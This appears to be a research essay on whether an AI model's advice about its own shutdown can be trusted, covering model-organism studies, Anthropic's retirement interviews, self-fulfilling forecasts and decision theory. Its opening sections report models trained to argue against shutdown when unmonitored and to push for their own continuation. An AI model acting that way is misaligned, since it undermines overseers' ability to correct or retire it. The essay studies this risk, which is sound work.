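Researchers have also trained models to argue for staying in operation, which lets them check whether questioning would reveal the tendency. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to argue against shutting down AI systems whenever the prompt said that nobody would review its answers. It gave fair advice otherwise, and a control model always gave fair advice.

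The arguments in the training data sound like ordinary prudence. In one example, an executive wants help announcing that the company will drop an AI documentation tool costing $95,000 a year. The biased answer estimates that doing the same work would take about $180,000 of engineers' time a year, and suggests delaying the decision. If that estimate were right, this could be good advice. The grading instructions treat proposals such as running both systems in parallel as mostly biased, so an impartial model that proposed this only to avoid a half-finished shutdown might also fail.

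Kane and colleagues then tried to get the models to admit the tendency. Some prompts asked about it directly and began a confession for the model to complete. Others had the model continue a document, such as a bug report, that described the tendency as fact. Each model answered each of ten such prompts 100 times. The biased model and the control revealed the tendency at indistinguishable rates, so whether a model confessed was no evidence of whether it was biased.

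A different method did separate them. Kane and colleagues briefly trained both models on 450 blatant examples of arguing against shutdown, letting only a small share of the trainable parameters change. When that share was 5%, the biased model took up the behaviour more readily than the control, presumably because it had already learned most of it. A laboratory has its own model's weights, so it could try this, but it would need suitable examples and a comparison. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a real tendency.

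de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, show how a bias can remain after its stated motive has gone. They trained a still smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, to argue for its own continuation by pointing to accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. In one test it played a university help desk during a change of account systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it available throughout the change.

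One version of the training answers recommended continuing on practical grounds alone, without mentioning the model's stake. The version with the most explicit first-person reasons produced the strongest self-preservation across 36 test conversations. The study didn't test whether questioning could expose a motive, but its training data illustrate why reading the advice may not be enough to reveal one, because an answer can omit the model's interests and still make the same recommendation.

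### Interviews before retirement

At least one developer already asks its models about their retirement. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to interview each model when deprecating it and to record any preferences it has about the development and use of future models, but does not promise to act on them. Anthropic also promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons for these commitments include users' attachment to particular models, uncertainty about whether models have interests that matter morally, and the risk that a model facing replacement will misbehave if it has no other recourse.

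In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its retirement were broadly neutral. They included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model said it was "at peace" with its retirement but hoped that its "spark" would endure in future models. It also wanted to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company committed to posting its essays weekly for at least three months. Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to paying users, mainly because of its distinctive character and popularity, but did not commit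 to doing the same for every later model.

Unlike the laboratory's board, which wants advice before it decides, Anthropic holds these interviews after it has decided to retire the model. The answer can't prevent the retirement, so a model has little to gain by misrepresenting the case for retirement. It might still gain by choosing its requests well, since Anthropic has granted several. Anthropic warns that the context, a model's doubts about whether the interview is genuine, and its trust in the company can all bias the answers.

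Another problem is that later models may have read about the policy. Anthropic trained Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 3 before publishing it, so they could have learned of it only from their interviewers. A model trained since then may have seen the questions, earlier answers and public reactions to them. If it says it is at peace, it may have no objection to retirement, or it may have learned that this is the expected reply. It may also regard retirement as less serious because Anthropic keeps the weights, in which case the policy has changed the preference the interview was meant to record.

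Observers already disagree about what calm answers from recent models mean. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight, who opposes current retirement practices, suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. The blogger thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them, but adds that nobody knows exactly what happened. thezvi's *Opus 4.8 Part 2* mentions a related worry that Claude was learning to tell Anthropic what it wanted to hear. A simpler explanation, that newer models really are less averse, also remains possible.

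Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all models are averse to retirement. Among models that have never come across the policy, suppose 90% of those without an aversion and 30% of those with one answer calmly. A calm answer then raises the chance that a model has no aversion from 50% to 75%. If exposure to the policy and earlier interviews raised those rates to 95% and 85%, a calm answer would raise the chance only to 53%. An objection would still be fairly strong evidence of aversion, because averse models would object three times as often as the others.

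## What publication adds to the causal graph

A published shutdown recommendation could reach later models, as a published retirement interview could. It would also reach users, rivals and regulators, perhaps while the board was still deciding. To make its effects easier to follow, we start with advice that only the board reads.

Private advice (R) affects the loss (Y) only through the decision (D), as in the chain R → D → Y. The model can therefore forecast the loss from each action without accounting for the effect of its own advice.

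### When a correct forecast is sure to exist

Boeken and colleagues prove when a forecaster can rely on this. Let F be a conditional forecast, which gives a probability distribution of the outcome for each action. F is correct if, for every action d,

F(Y | D=d) = P(Y | D=d, do(F)).

The right-hand side is the distribution of the outcome under action d after the forecaster has issued F. The outcome is forecast-invariant if the choice of F does not affect it, so that P(Y | D=d, do(F)) = P(Y | D=d). The laboratory's model gives its forecast and recommendation in the same message, so F and R have the same place in the graph.

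Suppose we know only the causal graph, which shows what may affect what but not how. By Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues, the following statements are then equivalent:

- Every mechanism that the graph allows has a correct conditional forecast.
- The outcome is forecast-invariant under every such mechanism.
- The action d-separates the forecast from the outcome, meaning that it blocks every path between them.

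One half of the proof covers the case where the action blocks every path. The distribution of losses after a shutdown is then the same whatever the model forecasts, so the model can report that distribution.

For the other half, suppose that the forecast can also affect the outcome through some variable V, bypassing the action. We need only one mechanism with no correct forecast. Take two different distributions, P₀ and P₁, and let V indicate whether the forecast gives P₁ for at least one action. If it does, let the outcome follow P₀ whatever the action, so the forecast is wrong wherever it gives P₁. Otherwise, let the outcome follow P₁, which the forecast never gives. Every forecast is therefore wrong for at least one action.

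Under the theorem, the graph alone can't guarantee that a correct forecast exists when a path is open, but one may still exist, as in the bank run with three fixed points. The laboratory's forecasts also have to be conditional on the severity of the fault U, because U confounds the relationship between the decision and the loss.

### One forecast that must fail and two that succeed

Boeken and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simplified forecast of Covid-19 cases. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. There will be few cases with distancing and many without it. No forecast can be correct, because a forecast above one half makes the true probability 0, and a forecast of one half or less makes it 1.

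Suppose the forecaster gives a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Policymakers impose distancing because it has the lower figure, and few cases follow. Both figures are correct, but only the second can be checked against what happened.

The same method works for the board that shuts its model down if the forecast risk of a serious failure exceeds 50%. No single forecast was correct in that case, but "70% if you keep it running, 5% if you shut it down" is correct whatever the board does.

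Forecasters can also avoid the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a project by Bracher and colleagues that forecast Covid-19 cases in Germany and Poland over periods too short for new policies to have much effect. A laboratory could do the same for its losses over the next few days, but most of the losses that matter to the board would come later.

In the Covid-19 example, the forecast affects cases only through policymakers. But if ordinary people read that many cases are certain without a distancing policy, they may stay at home even if the government does nothing. Cases would then stay low, and the 100% forecast would be wrong. Publishing advice about a shutdown can have a similar effect.

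### Paths that open after publication

Publication adds three paths to the laboratory's graph:

R → B → Y

R → B → D → Y

R → T → R′

B stands for other people's responses, as before. T is the published text, and R′ is the advice of a later model trained on T.

Suppose the laboratory publishes the advice "shut down" two weeks before the board meets. Customers don't know what the board will decide, but each has a reason to leave before the rest, because other providers can take on only so many new customers at a time. Rivals see an opportunity and release products they haven't finished testing. Some of the resulting losses occur even if the board keeps the model running. Conditioning on the board's decision, D, therefore no longer separates the advice from the loss, because the path R → B → Y remains open.

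Conditioning on B as well blocks that path. The model then has to forecast the loss for each combination of a decision and a public response, such as a shutdown during a rush to leave. But conditioning on B can also open another path. Suppose some customers have noticed the fault themselves, so that its severity affects both how many leave and how large the loss is. If customers stay calm after reading "shut down", the fault is probably minor, and the loss will be lower for that reason. In the graph, this path is R → B ← U → Y, with two arrows colliding at B. The model must therefore condition its forecast on D, B and U together.

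It also helps to treat the different responses as separate variables. Boeken and colleagues show in an appendix that merging several variables into one can hide the fact that together they separate a forecast from an outcome. Suppose that users respond to the advice, while rivals ignore it and respond only to the state of the market, which also affects the laboratory's loss. If we combine both groups' responses into B, the advice appears to affect a variable that shares an unrecorded cause with the loss. Conditioning on the users' response is enough to block the new path when that response has its own variable.

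**Pressure on the board.** A regulator may ask why the laboratory is still running a model that recommended its own shutdown, and an insurer may refuse to cover it. Both make compliance more likely. Executives may instead defy the published advice, to show that software doesn't run the company. If public pressure affected only the decision, it wouldn't undermine a forecast conditional on D. But an alarmed public can both push the board towards a shutdown and make the shutdown more damaging. B is then a common cause of D and Y, so the forecast should again condition on it.

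Publication could in principle improve compliance enough to outweigh the harm from a hasty public reaction. When the board might take only half-measures, private advice to shut down had an expected loss of 50 − 30c, where c is the probability that the board completes the shutdown. Suppose publication adds 15 to the loss, whether or not the board finishes. Publication then reduces the expected loss only if it raises c by more than 0.5. Public pressure could do that for a very unreliable board, but not for one whose c is already 0.5 or higher, because c cannot exceed 1.

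Journalists and bloggers discuss the recommendation, and developers include their articles in the training data of later models. When another board asks one of those models about a similar fault, the model's answer may partly repeat the earlier recommendation. A board that counts the two as independent opinions will be too confident.

Suppose each model, judging for itself, picks the better action 70% of the time. If two independent models agree, they are right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. Now suppose that half the time, the second model copies the first model's answer. The probability that both are right is then 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, so when they agree, they are right only about 75% of the time. To interpret the second opinion, the board would need to know what the second model had read about the first.

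The decisions that follow from published advice also shape later training data, as they did for the retrained alarm. Fybish and Susnjak note that such feedback may become visible only after a system has been in use for some time.

Some recent evidence suggests that text about AI affects how models trained on it behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. More text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later training. But the researchers added synthetic documents in bulk, so a single published recommendation would probably have a much smaller effect, unless many people wrote about it.

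### Right in private and wrong in public

Publication can reverse the ranking even if the board is certain to follow the advice. Suppose that the public reacts to "shut down" with the following additional losses:

| | Loss after private advice | Added by hasty migration | Added by rivals' haste | Loss after "shut down" is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 20 | 12 | 3 | 35 |
| Continue | 30 | 1 | 1 | 32 |

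Haste does more damage if the model is shut down than if it continues. An orderly shutdown does little damage because the laboratory moves its users' work gradually. In a rushed shutdown, some users lose data, others find no new provider before the servers go off, and those who do move have to depend on products that rivals released too early. If the board announces that the model will continue, most users stay where they are.

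In private, the model was right to recommend a shutdown, because shutting down would lose 20 units and continuing would lose 30. Once the advice is public, the board follows it and the laboratory loses 35, when continuing would have lost 32. A board that understood this would no longer want to follow the advice, so the recommendation would fail the obedience constraint. But ignoring the advice would reduce the loss by only 3 units, because most of the damage comes from the public's reaction, which the board can no longer avoid by continuing.

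The reversal also requires that publication be likely to set off the rush. Let h be the chance that it does. The expected loss is then 20 + 15h from shutting down and 30 + 2h from continuing, so continuing is better only if h is above 10/13, or about 77%. At h = 0.5, shutting down is still better, with an expected loss of 27.5 compared with 31, but its advantage has fallen to 3.5 units from 10 at h = 0.

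All four losses in "20 or 30 if the public stays calm, 35 or 32 if it rushes" can be correct at once, and they remain correct after publication if nothing besides D and B connects the advice to the loss. Conditioning on both variables achieves this, but the board must still judge how the public will react.

### Before the decision, after it, or never

If the laboratory publishes the advice only after the board has decided, the public's response cannot affect the decision. It can still affect the loss, though people will mostly be reacting to the decision itself. Suppose the board decides on a shutdown, reserves space with other providers and announces a date for each group of users. Users then have little reason to rush, and publishing the model's agreement at the same time has little further effect, so the loss might stay close to 20.

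Late publication does more harm if the board rejected the advice. Users who learn that the laboratory is still running a model that recommended its own shutdown may leave, which could raise the loss from continuing from 30 towards 32. They may also press the board to reconsider. Whether publication comes after the decision can be unclear, because an orderly shutdown takes months. Advice published in the second month comes after the board has decided to begin the shutdown but before it has decided to finish it.

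Simply expecting publication can change a model's private advice. Suppose the model assigns probability q to its answer leaking before the board acts. Suppose also that the board always complies and that a leaked "continue" would alarm nobody. Then "shut down" has an expected loss of 20(1 − q) + 35q = 20 + 15q, compared with 30 for "continue". If q is above 2/3, a model that minimizes expected loss recommends continuing.

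If the answer stays private, the laboratory loses 30 instead of 20 because the model expected a leak. This is another case of a contaminated ranking. A promise of secrecy would help only if the model believed it.

The board may anticipate publication too. If its members know that the advice will be published next year, they may follow it to avoid blame later. In that case, the publication rule influences the decision even if it allows publication only afterwards.

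### Auditors' warnings

Auditors' opinions are the closest real case in which researchers have measured the effects. In the United States, an auditor must state whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for the next twelve months. Accountants call a statement of such doubt a going-concern opinion, and a public company that receives one must disclose it. Lenders may then withdraw credit or charge more, and some loan contracts raise the interest rate automatically. If customers also leave, competitors grow stronger.

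Companies that receive going concern opinions go bankrupt far more often than others. This could be because auditors are good at spotting companies in trouble, or because the warning itself helps to cause the bankruptcy. Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions*, call the first possibility prediction and the second inducement.

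Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues (2021) try to separate the two in *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, using a causal graph much like the laboratory's. The auditor's private information U affects both the opinion and the bankruptcy, and the opinion may also affect the bankruptcy directly. Nobody can randomise these opinions, and because companies choose their own auditors, any feature of the auditor is a doubtful instrument.

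The data cover 20,773 yearly observations of American companies from 2000 to 2014. Of 1,535 companies with adverse opinions, 282 (18%) filed for bankruptcy within a year. Of the 19,238 others, 240 (1.2%) did. Papakostas and colleagues adjust for debt, cash, share price and other public information. They then calculate how large the inducement effect would be under different assumptions about what auditors know privately:

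| Assumed private information (standard deviation) | Average ratio of bankruptcy risk with an opinion to risk without one | 95% interval | Average increase in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little (0.1) | 111 | 39.6 to 279 | 10.0 |
| Moderate (0.5) | 33.9 | 11.8 to 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Substantial (1) | 4.1 | 1.8 to 9.8 | 0.7 |
| Substantial and mostly bad news (1.05) | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.5 | 0.3 |

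The more auditors know privately, the less of the association has to come from the warning itself. The ratios look enormous partly because healthy companies start with almost no risk. Under the moderate assumption, an adverse opinion would have raised Apple's risk in 2001 from about 0.1% to 2.4%, a large ratio but an increase of only about 2 percentage points. Blockbuster did receive an adverse opinion in 2009, and its estimated risk was 10.7% with the opinion and would have been 2.9% without it.

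Papakostas and colleagues conclude that there is evidence of inducement under plausible assumptions. The evidence is weaker than the intervals suggest, because the method assumes that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely, which forces every ratio to be at least 1. In practice, a warning might prompt managers to cut costs or find a new lender in time. Carey and colleagues, who compared Australian companies with and without a first adverse opinion in a 2008 paper, found no sign that the opinions were self-fulfilling. Some inducement seems likely, but the average increase in risk could be anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to about 10 points.

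Most companies whose auditors publicly warn that they may fail do not enter bankruptcy within a year. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* examines 2,921 first-time going-concern opinions issued in the United States from 1999 to 2015 and finds that 16.8% of the companies entered bankruptcy within a year.

Auditors also seem to allow for the effects of publication before they give an opinion. *There's No Place Like Home*, a paper on auditors' judgement, cites work by Kida from 1980 on their reluctance to issue opinions that might be self-fulfilling. A model makes the same adjustment when it advises "continue" because its advice might leak. But the paper also cites a 1997 finding by Mutchler and colleagues that bad press about a client makes an adverse opinion more likely, and a 2003 experiment by Joe that traced this to auditors giving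 too much weight to bad news they already had. A model that searches the news before advising might make the same mistake and treat reports of its own earlier advice as new evidence.

An auditor's warning resembles a shutdown recommendation in that the adviser has inside knowledge, the warning concerns whether something will continue, and lenders and customers can bring about what they fear. But an auditor doesn't recommend closing the company, and boards are often forced into bankruptcy. The studies therefore provide evidence mainly about the path R → B → Y, and little about whether publicity makes a board follow advice.

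### Election forecasts

Researchers can assign election forecasts at random in experiments, which avoids the problem of auditors' private information. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a poll-based forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected vote share, some the probability of winning, and some both. A 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw the 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%.

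A second experiment measured behaviour in a voting game. Each of 1,171 participants started with $15 and played five rounds. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. A decisive vote was worth $4, so voting paid only if the chance of being decisive was above one in four. Before each round, players saw a randomly assigned forecast. Voting fell by about 3.4 percentage points when the forecast probability of winning was 20 points away from even odds, and by about 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

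In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute that followed. The forecaster Nate Silver argued that the evidence didn't support the claims. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, agreed that people read too much into probabilities, but found no significant effect on intentions to vote among 854 people. Westwood and colleagues had also found little effect on intentions. They replied that this was to be expected, because 93% of their participants said they would vote, and saying so takes no effort. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to settle the matter and remained undecided about whether forecasts could swing an election.

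A later study points in the other direction. For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a working forecast website for the 2022 governors' elections and followed 1,327 people in 15 states. Seeing the forecasts slightly increased people's intentions to take part in the elections and heightened their emotions. The size of these effects depended on how the website displayed the forecasts. The study didn't measure whether people voted.

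Two real cases show that the public can react to forecasts and early results. Westwood and colleagues cite research on French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. They also describe election night in 2018, when a fault in the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Betting odds on a Republican win rose above even, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Because the forecast was wrong, these market moves are unlikely to reflect real news about the votes, though a single episode can't rule out other causes.

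The election experiments are useful here mainly as a warning about wording. If people mistake an 87% chance of winning for a landslide, they may take "shut down" to mean that the model is dangerous, when the advice meant only that one loss was 10 units lower than another. Elections are a poor model of a shutdown in most other respects. A forecaster doesn't recommend a result, no board decides it, and a voter who stays at home loses much less than a business that loses its software.

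### Published stress tests

Bank supervisors have to decide whether to publish warnings that could start the runs they fear. In a stress test, a supervisor estimates how much each bank would lose in a specified recession. The result is a forecast conditional on the state of the economy rather than on a decision. In May 2009, the US Federal Reserve published results for 19 large banks and named ten that needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. The Treasury had already promised to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it from investors. Nine of the ten met the requirement within about six months without new public money.

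Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied how share prices moved when the results came out. Investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares did worse at banks with larger shortfalls than investors had expected. By the same logic, publishing "shut down" would affect users who had thought the model sound more than those who already suspected a serious fault.

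Theory does not support a general rule that supervisors should be open. In a 2018 model by Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, banks can insure one another against losses as long as nobody knows which of them are weak, and disclosure makes this impossible. But if investors think badly enough of banks in general, the arrangement fails unless the supervisor discloses something. The situation is roughly similar for a laboratory's users, who share capacity at other providers and can all move there safely if they move gradually, but not if bad news makes them move at once.

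The 2009 bank stress tests resemble a shutdown recommendation in that the supervisor had inside information and depositors or investors could have run. The main difference is that the Treasury's promise gave them less reason to run. A laboratory that published its model's advice without first arranging an alternative for its users would be in a weaker position, so the calm in 2009 is little evidence that publication would be safe.

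Reassurance can also fail. In July 2010, European supervisors published stress tests of 91 banks, and only seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, yet Ireland needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks. A model's published recommendation to keep it running might do just as little to keep worried users, especially if they suspected the model had a stake in the answer.

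## When a published ranking makes itself false, and what can be published instead

Suppose publishing "shut down" starts a rush that makes continuing the better option, with a loss of 32 against 35 for shutting down. Changing the published answer to "continue" can also cause harm. Users may stop keeping backups and build more of their work on the model, and the laboratory may move engineers to other projects, so a later failure would do more damage. Suppose this complacency raises the loss from continuing to 34 and leaves the loss from an orderly shutdown at 20.

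| What the laboratory publishes | Loss from shutting down | Loss from continuing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 30 | shut down |
| "Shut down" | 35 | 32 | continue |
| "Continue" | 20 | 34 | shut down |

Publishing either ranking makes it false. After the model publishes "shut down", continuing is better by 3, and after it publishes "continue", shutting down is better by 14. The model therefore has no true ranking to publish, even if it has every figure in the table.

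If the board always follows the published advice, "continue" is still slightly better advice than "shut down", because it leads to a loss of 34 instead of 35. But "continue" is false as a comparison of actions, since shutting the model down after publishing it would reduce the loss to 20. Doing that would deceive users, who would then have little reason to believe published advice again. The board could get the same loss of 20 without the deception by saying nothing until the shutdown is under way.

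### Why the only stable report is a tie

The proof that a public forecast can stay accurate once published requires a quantity that can vary continuously, such as a probability. When the traffic forecast alternated between 10% and 90%, the forecaster could publish 50% instead. A ranking of two options has only two possible values, so there is no ranking halfway between "shut down" and "continue".

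Hedged wording might keep a report from making its own ranking false. Let p be how strongly the public takes the report to favour shutting down, from 0 for a plain "continue" to 1 for a plain "shut down". If the public's reaction grows in proportion to p, the loss is 20 + 15p from shutting down and 34 − 2p from continuing. The two losses are equal, at about 32.4, when p = 14/17, or about 0.82.

A ranking shows which option has the lower loss, but not by how much. If p is below 14/17, shutting down has the lower loss and the correct ranking is an unqualified "shut down", which has strength 1. If p is above 14/17, the correct ranking is an unqualified "continue", which has strength 0. Only a report that the two options are equally good stays true once published, and it must be worded so that the public reacts with a strength of exactly 14/17. That report gives the board no reason to choose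 either option.

The report at p = 14/17 is also the worst one to publish if the board can choose freely afterwards. The better option has a loss of 32.4 there, compared with 20 at p = 0, 27.5 at p = 0.5 and 32 at p = 1. Because one option's loss rises with p and the other's falls, the smaller loss is greatest where the two are equal. A model searching for a ranking that would stay true after publication could therefore find one only at the value of p where the board's smaller loss is greatest.

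### Death in Damascus

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, choices that undermine themselves. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) gives the best-known example, *Death in Damascus*. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death will go to the city named in an appointment book, which was written weeks ago from very reliable predictions, and the man will die only if he is there. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If he decides to flee, his decision is strong evidence that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. If he then decides to stay, Aleppo looks safer for the same reason.

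The two main theories of rational choice handle this differently. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what would probably be true given that the person did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. On the evidential theory, the man should expect to die whichever city he chooses, so he may as well choose the more comfortable one. On the causal theory, he should go wherever he currently thinks Death is less likely to be, but as soon as he decides on a city, he will think Death is more likely to be there.

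The laboratory's problem is easier than the man's in one respect, because the published text causes the public's reaction, whereas the man's choice is only evidence of what is written in the book. Causal decision theory can therefore compare the possible texts, or silence, by their effects, as in the first table. The ranking of actions inside the text still can't be made stable. The problem would be closer to the man's if users could ask a copy of the same model beforehand. They would already have reacted to the answer they expected, so the model's leaning towards "shut down" would be evidence that the rush had begun.

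An Alignment Forum article with the same title, *death in damascus*, describes a third approach, updateless decision theory, which evaluates a person's whole policy for responding to warnings. The analysis starts with how Death decides whom to warn. Death can't truthfully warn everybody who is about to die, because some of them would respond by going to a city where they would survive. A laboratory can likewise choose a policy for publishing advice before it knows what the advice will be, and that policy affects what readers infer from a particular answer or from silence.

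### Ratifiability and its limits

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such choices in 1983. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the person has decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a formal version. Let U(B | A) be the expected utility of act B, calculated with the probabilities the person would have after learning that they will do A. Then A is ratifiable if

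U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

For the laboratory, "shut down" passes the test if shutting down has a lower loss than continuing once people have read "shut down". It fails, because shutting down then has a loss of 35 and continuing has a loss of 32. "Continue" fails by more, because once people have read "continue", continuing has a loss of 34 and shutting down has a loss of 20. The obedience constraint uses the same comparison, since it requires that a board that has heard the advice would want to follow it.

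When a ratifiable option exists, the test is a good guide. Skyrms proves that if the chosen act stays ratifiable until the moment of choice, and the probabilities it depends on change continuously during deliberation, the act has the highest expected utility at that moment. But there may be no ratifiable option. In an example Skyrms calls the Mean Demon, a reliable predictor sets a trap on the option it expects a person to take. The person loses 50 if the trap is on the first option and they take it, and 100 if it is on the second and they take that. Neither option is ratifiable, and the two are equally good only if the person thinks the trap is on the first with probability 2/3, when the expected loss is 33.3 either way. People who know that they will choose an option with the highest expected utility then can't infer from this which one they will choose. The board is in the same position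 at the 14/17 tie.

There may also be too many ratifiable options. A benevolent version of the demon rewards people for doing what it predicted, with 1 for the first option and 2 for the second. Both options are ratifiable, because each is best once a person has settled on it, so the test doesn't favour the larger reward.

Tossing a coin can restore a ratifiable option, provided that the toss carries no penalty and the demon can't predict it. Skyrms warns that we can't take this for granted. A coin toss wouldn't help the laboratory, because the public reacts only to the text it reads. If the model tossed a coin between "shut down" and "continue", readers would still see one or the other, and their reaction would make it false.

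### Deliberating towards the tie

Skyrms also models deliberation as a process in which people gradually revise the probabilities of their own acts. They compare each option with their present state of indecision and shift probability towards the options that look better. They then repeat the comparison, because the shift gives them new information about what they will probably do.

A model could revise a draft in the same way before anyone reads it. Suppose it starts with a plain "continue" and raises p by 0.02 for every unit by which shutting down would be better. At p = 0 the advantage is 14, so p rises to 0.28. The advantage is then 9.24, and p rises to about 0.46. After five revisions p is 0.72, and after ten it is 0.81, close to the tie at 0.82. If the model instead moved p by 0.12 per unit, keeping it between 0 and 1, p would alternate between 1 and 0.64 forever. Skyrms mentions a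 similar danger, that a short-sighted deliberator may never reach a decision in some awkward cases.

This explains how someone might become stuck, but not what to do next. The man still has to choose where to spend the following day. *Dicing with death* suggests that causal decision theory arguably doesn't recommend indecision in his case. Skyrms allows that someone who foresees that no option is ratifiable may ignore ratifiability and take the option with the highest current expected utility, even if they will regret it later. That seems the most useful advice for a board, which can choose the text with the smaller loss even if the text will embarrass it.

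The method also requires people to assign probabilities to their own acts, which Levi thought they couldn't do while deliberating. The laboratory's draft avoids that dispute because p measures the public's reaction, which the model doesn't choose directly.

### Stable forecasts with bad results

Even a stable forecast may bear little relation to what would have happened without it. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a perverse donor who always gives £1 less than forecast. The only correct forecast is that the donor will give nothing, however much they had meant to give. Suppose 100 of the laboratory's 1,000 business customers would leave if it made no forecast, but whenever it publishes one, one more customer leaves than forecast, up to all 1,000. The only correct forecast is then that all 1,000 will leave. If one fewer left than forecast, the only correct forecast would be zero.

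People seldom react so uniformly, and the danger depends on how strongly they react. Suppose each extra unit in the forecast changes the outcome by at most s units, with s below 1. Let q be the outcome without a forecast and f(q) the outcome after somebody publishes q. The forecast that stays correct after publication then differs from q by at most |f(q) − q|/(1 − s). If publishing q changes the outcome by 5, this limit is 10 when s is 0.5 and 100 when s is 0.95. There is no limit when s reaches 1, as with the customers who always outdo the forecast. A laboratory should therefore be most suspicious of a stable forecast when each departure makes the next one more likely.

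*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who aims for accuracy can settle on a bad outcome even when forecasting a good one would be equally accurate. In the paper's game, each member of a group decides whether to give up part of an endowment for the common good. If enough people contribute, everyone keeps what they have left, but if too few do, everyone risks losing it. A forecaster publishes a prediction of who will contribute, and in the simplest version everyone believes it. Each person then contributes only if the forecast implies that the group would be exactly one contributor short without them.

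Suppose a group of ten people needs five contributors to succeed. Contributing costs 20% of the endowment, and failure carries a 40% risk of losing everything. After each round, the forecaster publishes what people just did as the forecast for the next round.

| First forecast of contributors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

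If the first forecast is 4, the six people expected not to contribute each see that the group is one short, so all six contribute. The next forecast is 6, so nobody feels needed and nobody contributes. Forecasts of 5 and 0 are both perfectly accurate once established, but people keep 90% of their endowments on average at 5 and expect to keep only 60% at 0. If every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely to be the first forecast, the group has a 1 in 11 chance of settling at 5. With 100 people and a threshold of 50, the chance of settling at the threshold is 1 in 101. Góis and colleagues prove that, in a group where everyone affects everyone else, the probability of ending with no contributors approaches 1 as the group grows.

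The theorem assumes that people trust the forecaster completely and all respond to each forecast at once, which makes the collapse faster and more certain than it would be among real people. Góis and colleagues relax the assumption of complete trust by simulating 20 people on a network who trust the forecaster less after it makes mistakes. Training the forecaster for accuracy still led to very little cooperation unless the threshold was 20% or 30%. Training it for welfare produced more cooperation but less accurate forecasts, and required knowing how people decide. The results are good evidence that accuracy alone is an unsafe target, but they only weakly indicate how often a real forecast would do this much harm. An orderly exit from the laboratory's model is similar, because waiting is worthwhile for each user only if enough others wait. A model that kept correcting a public forecast of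 departures might therefore end up accurately forecasting a mass exit.

### Who should choose among correct forecasts

If the newspaper in the bank-run example kept correcting its last figure, its first guess would determine which correct forecast it ended up with. Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety in this, because the forecaster doesn't choose among the correct forecasts to serve a goal of its own. But a forecast reached this way can harm the bank's customers as much as one chosen deliberately.

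Góis and colleagues discuss two views that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi set out in 2023. On the mitigation view, forecasters should allow for people's reactions and look for stable, accurate forecasts. On the appraisal view, we should also judge a forecast by what it causes, such as the deaths that a pandemic warning prevents. The objection to appraisal is that it brings moral and political values into a forecast, for example when a forecaster weighs public health against individual freedom. The game shows that mitigation involves such values too, because stopping at the first stable forecast can mean accepting the worse outcome.

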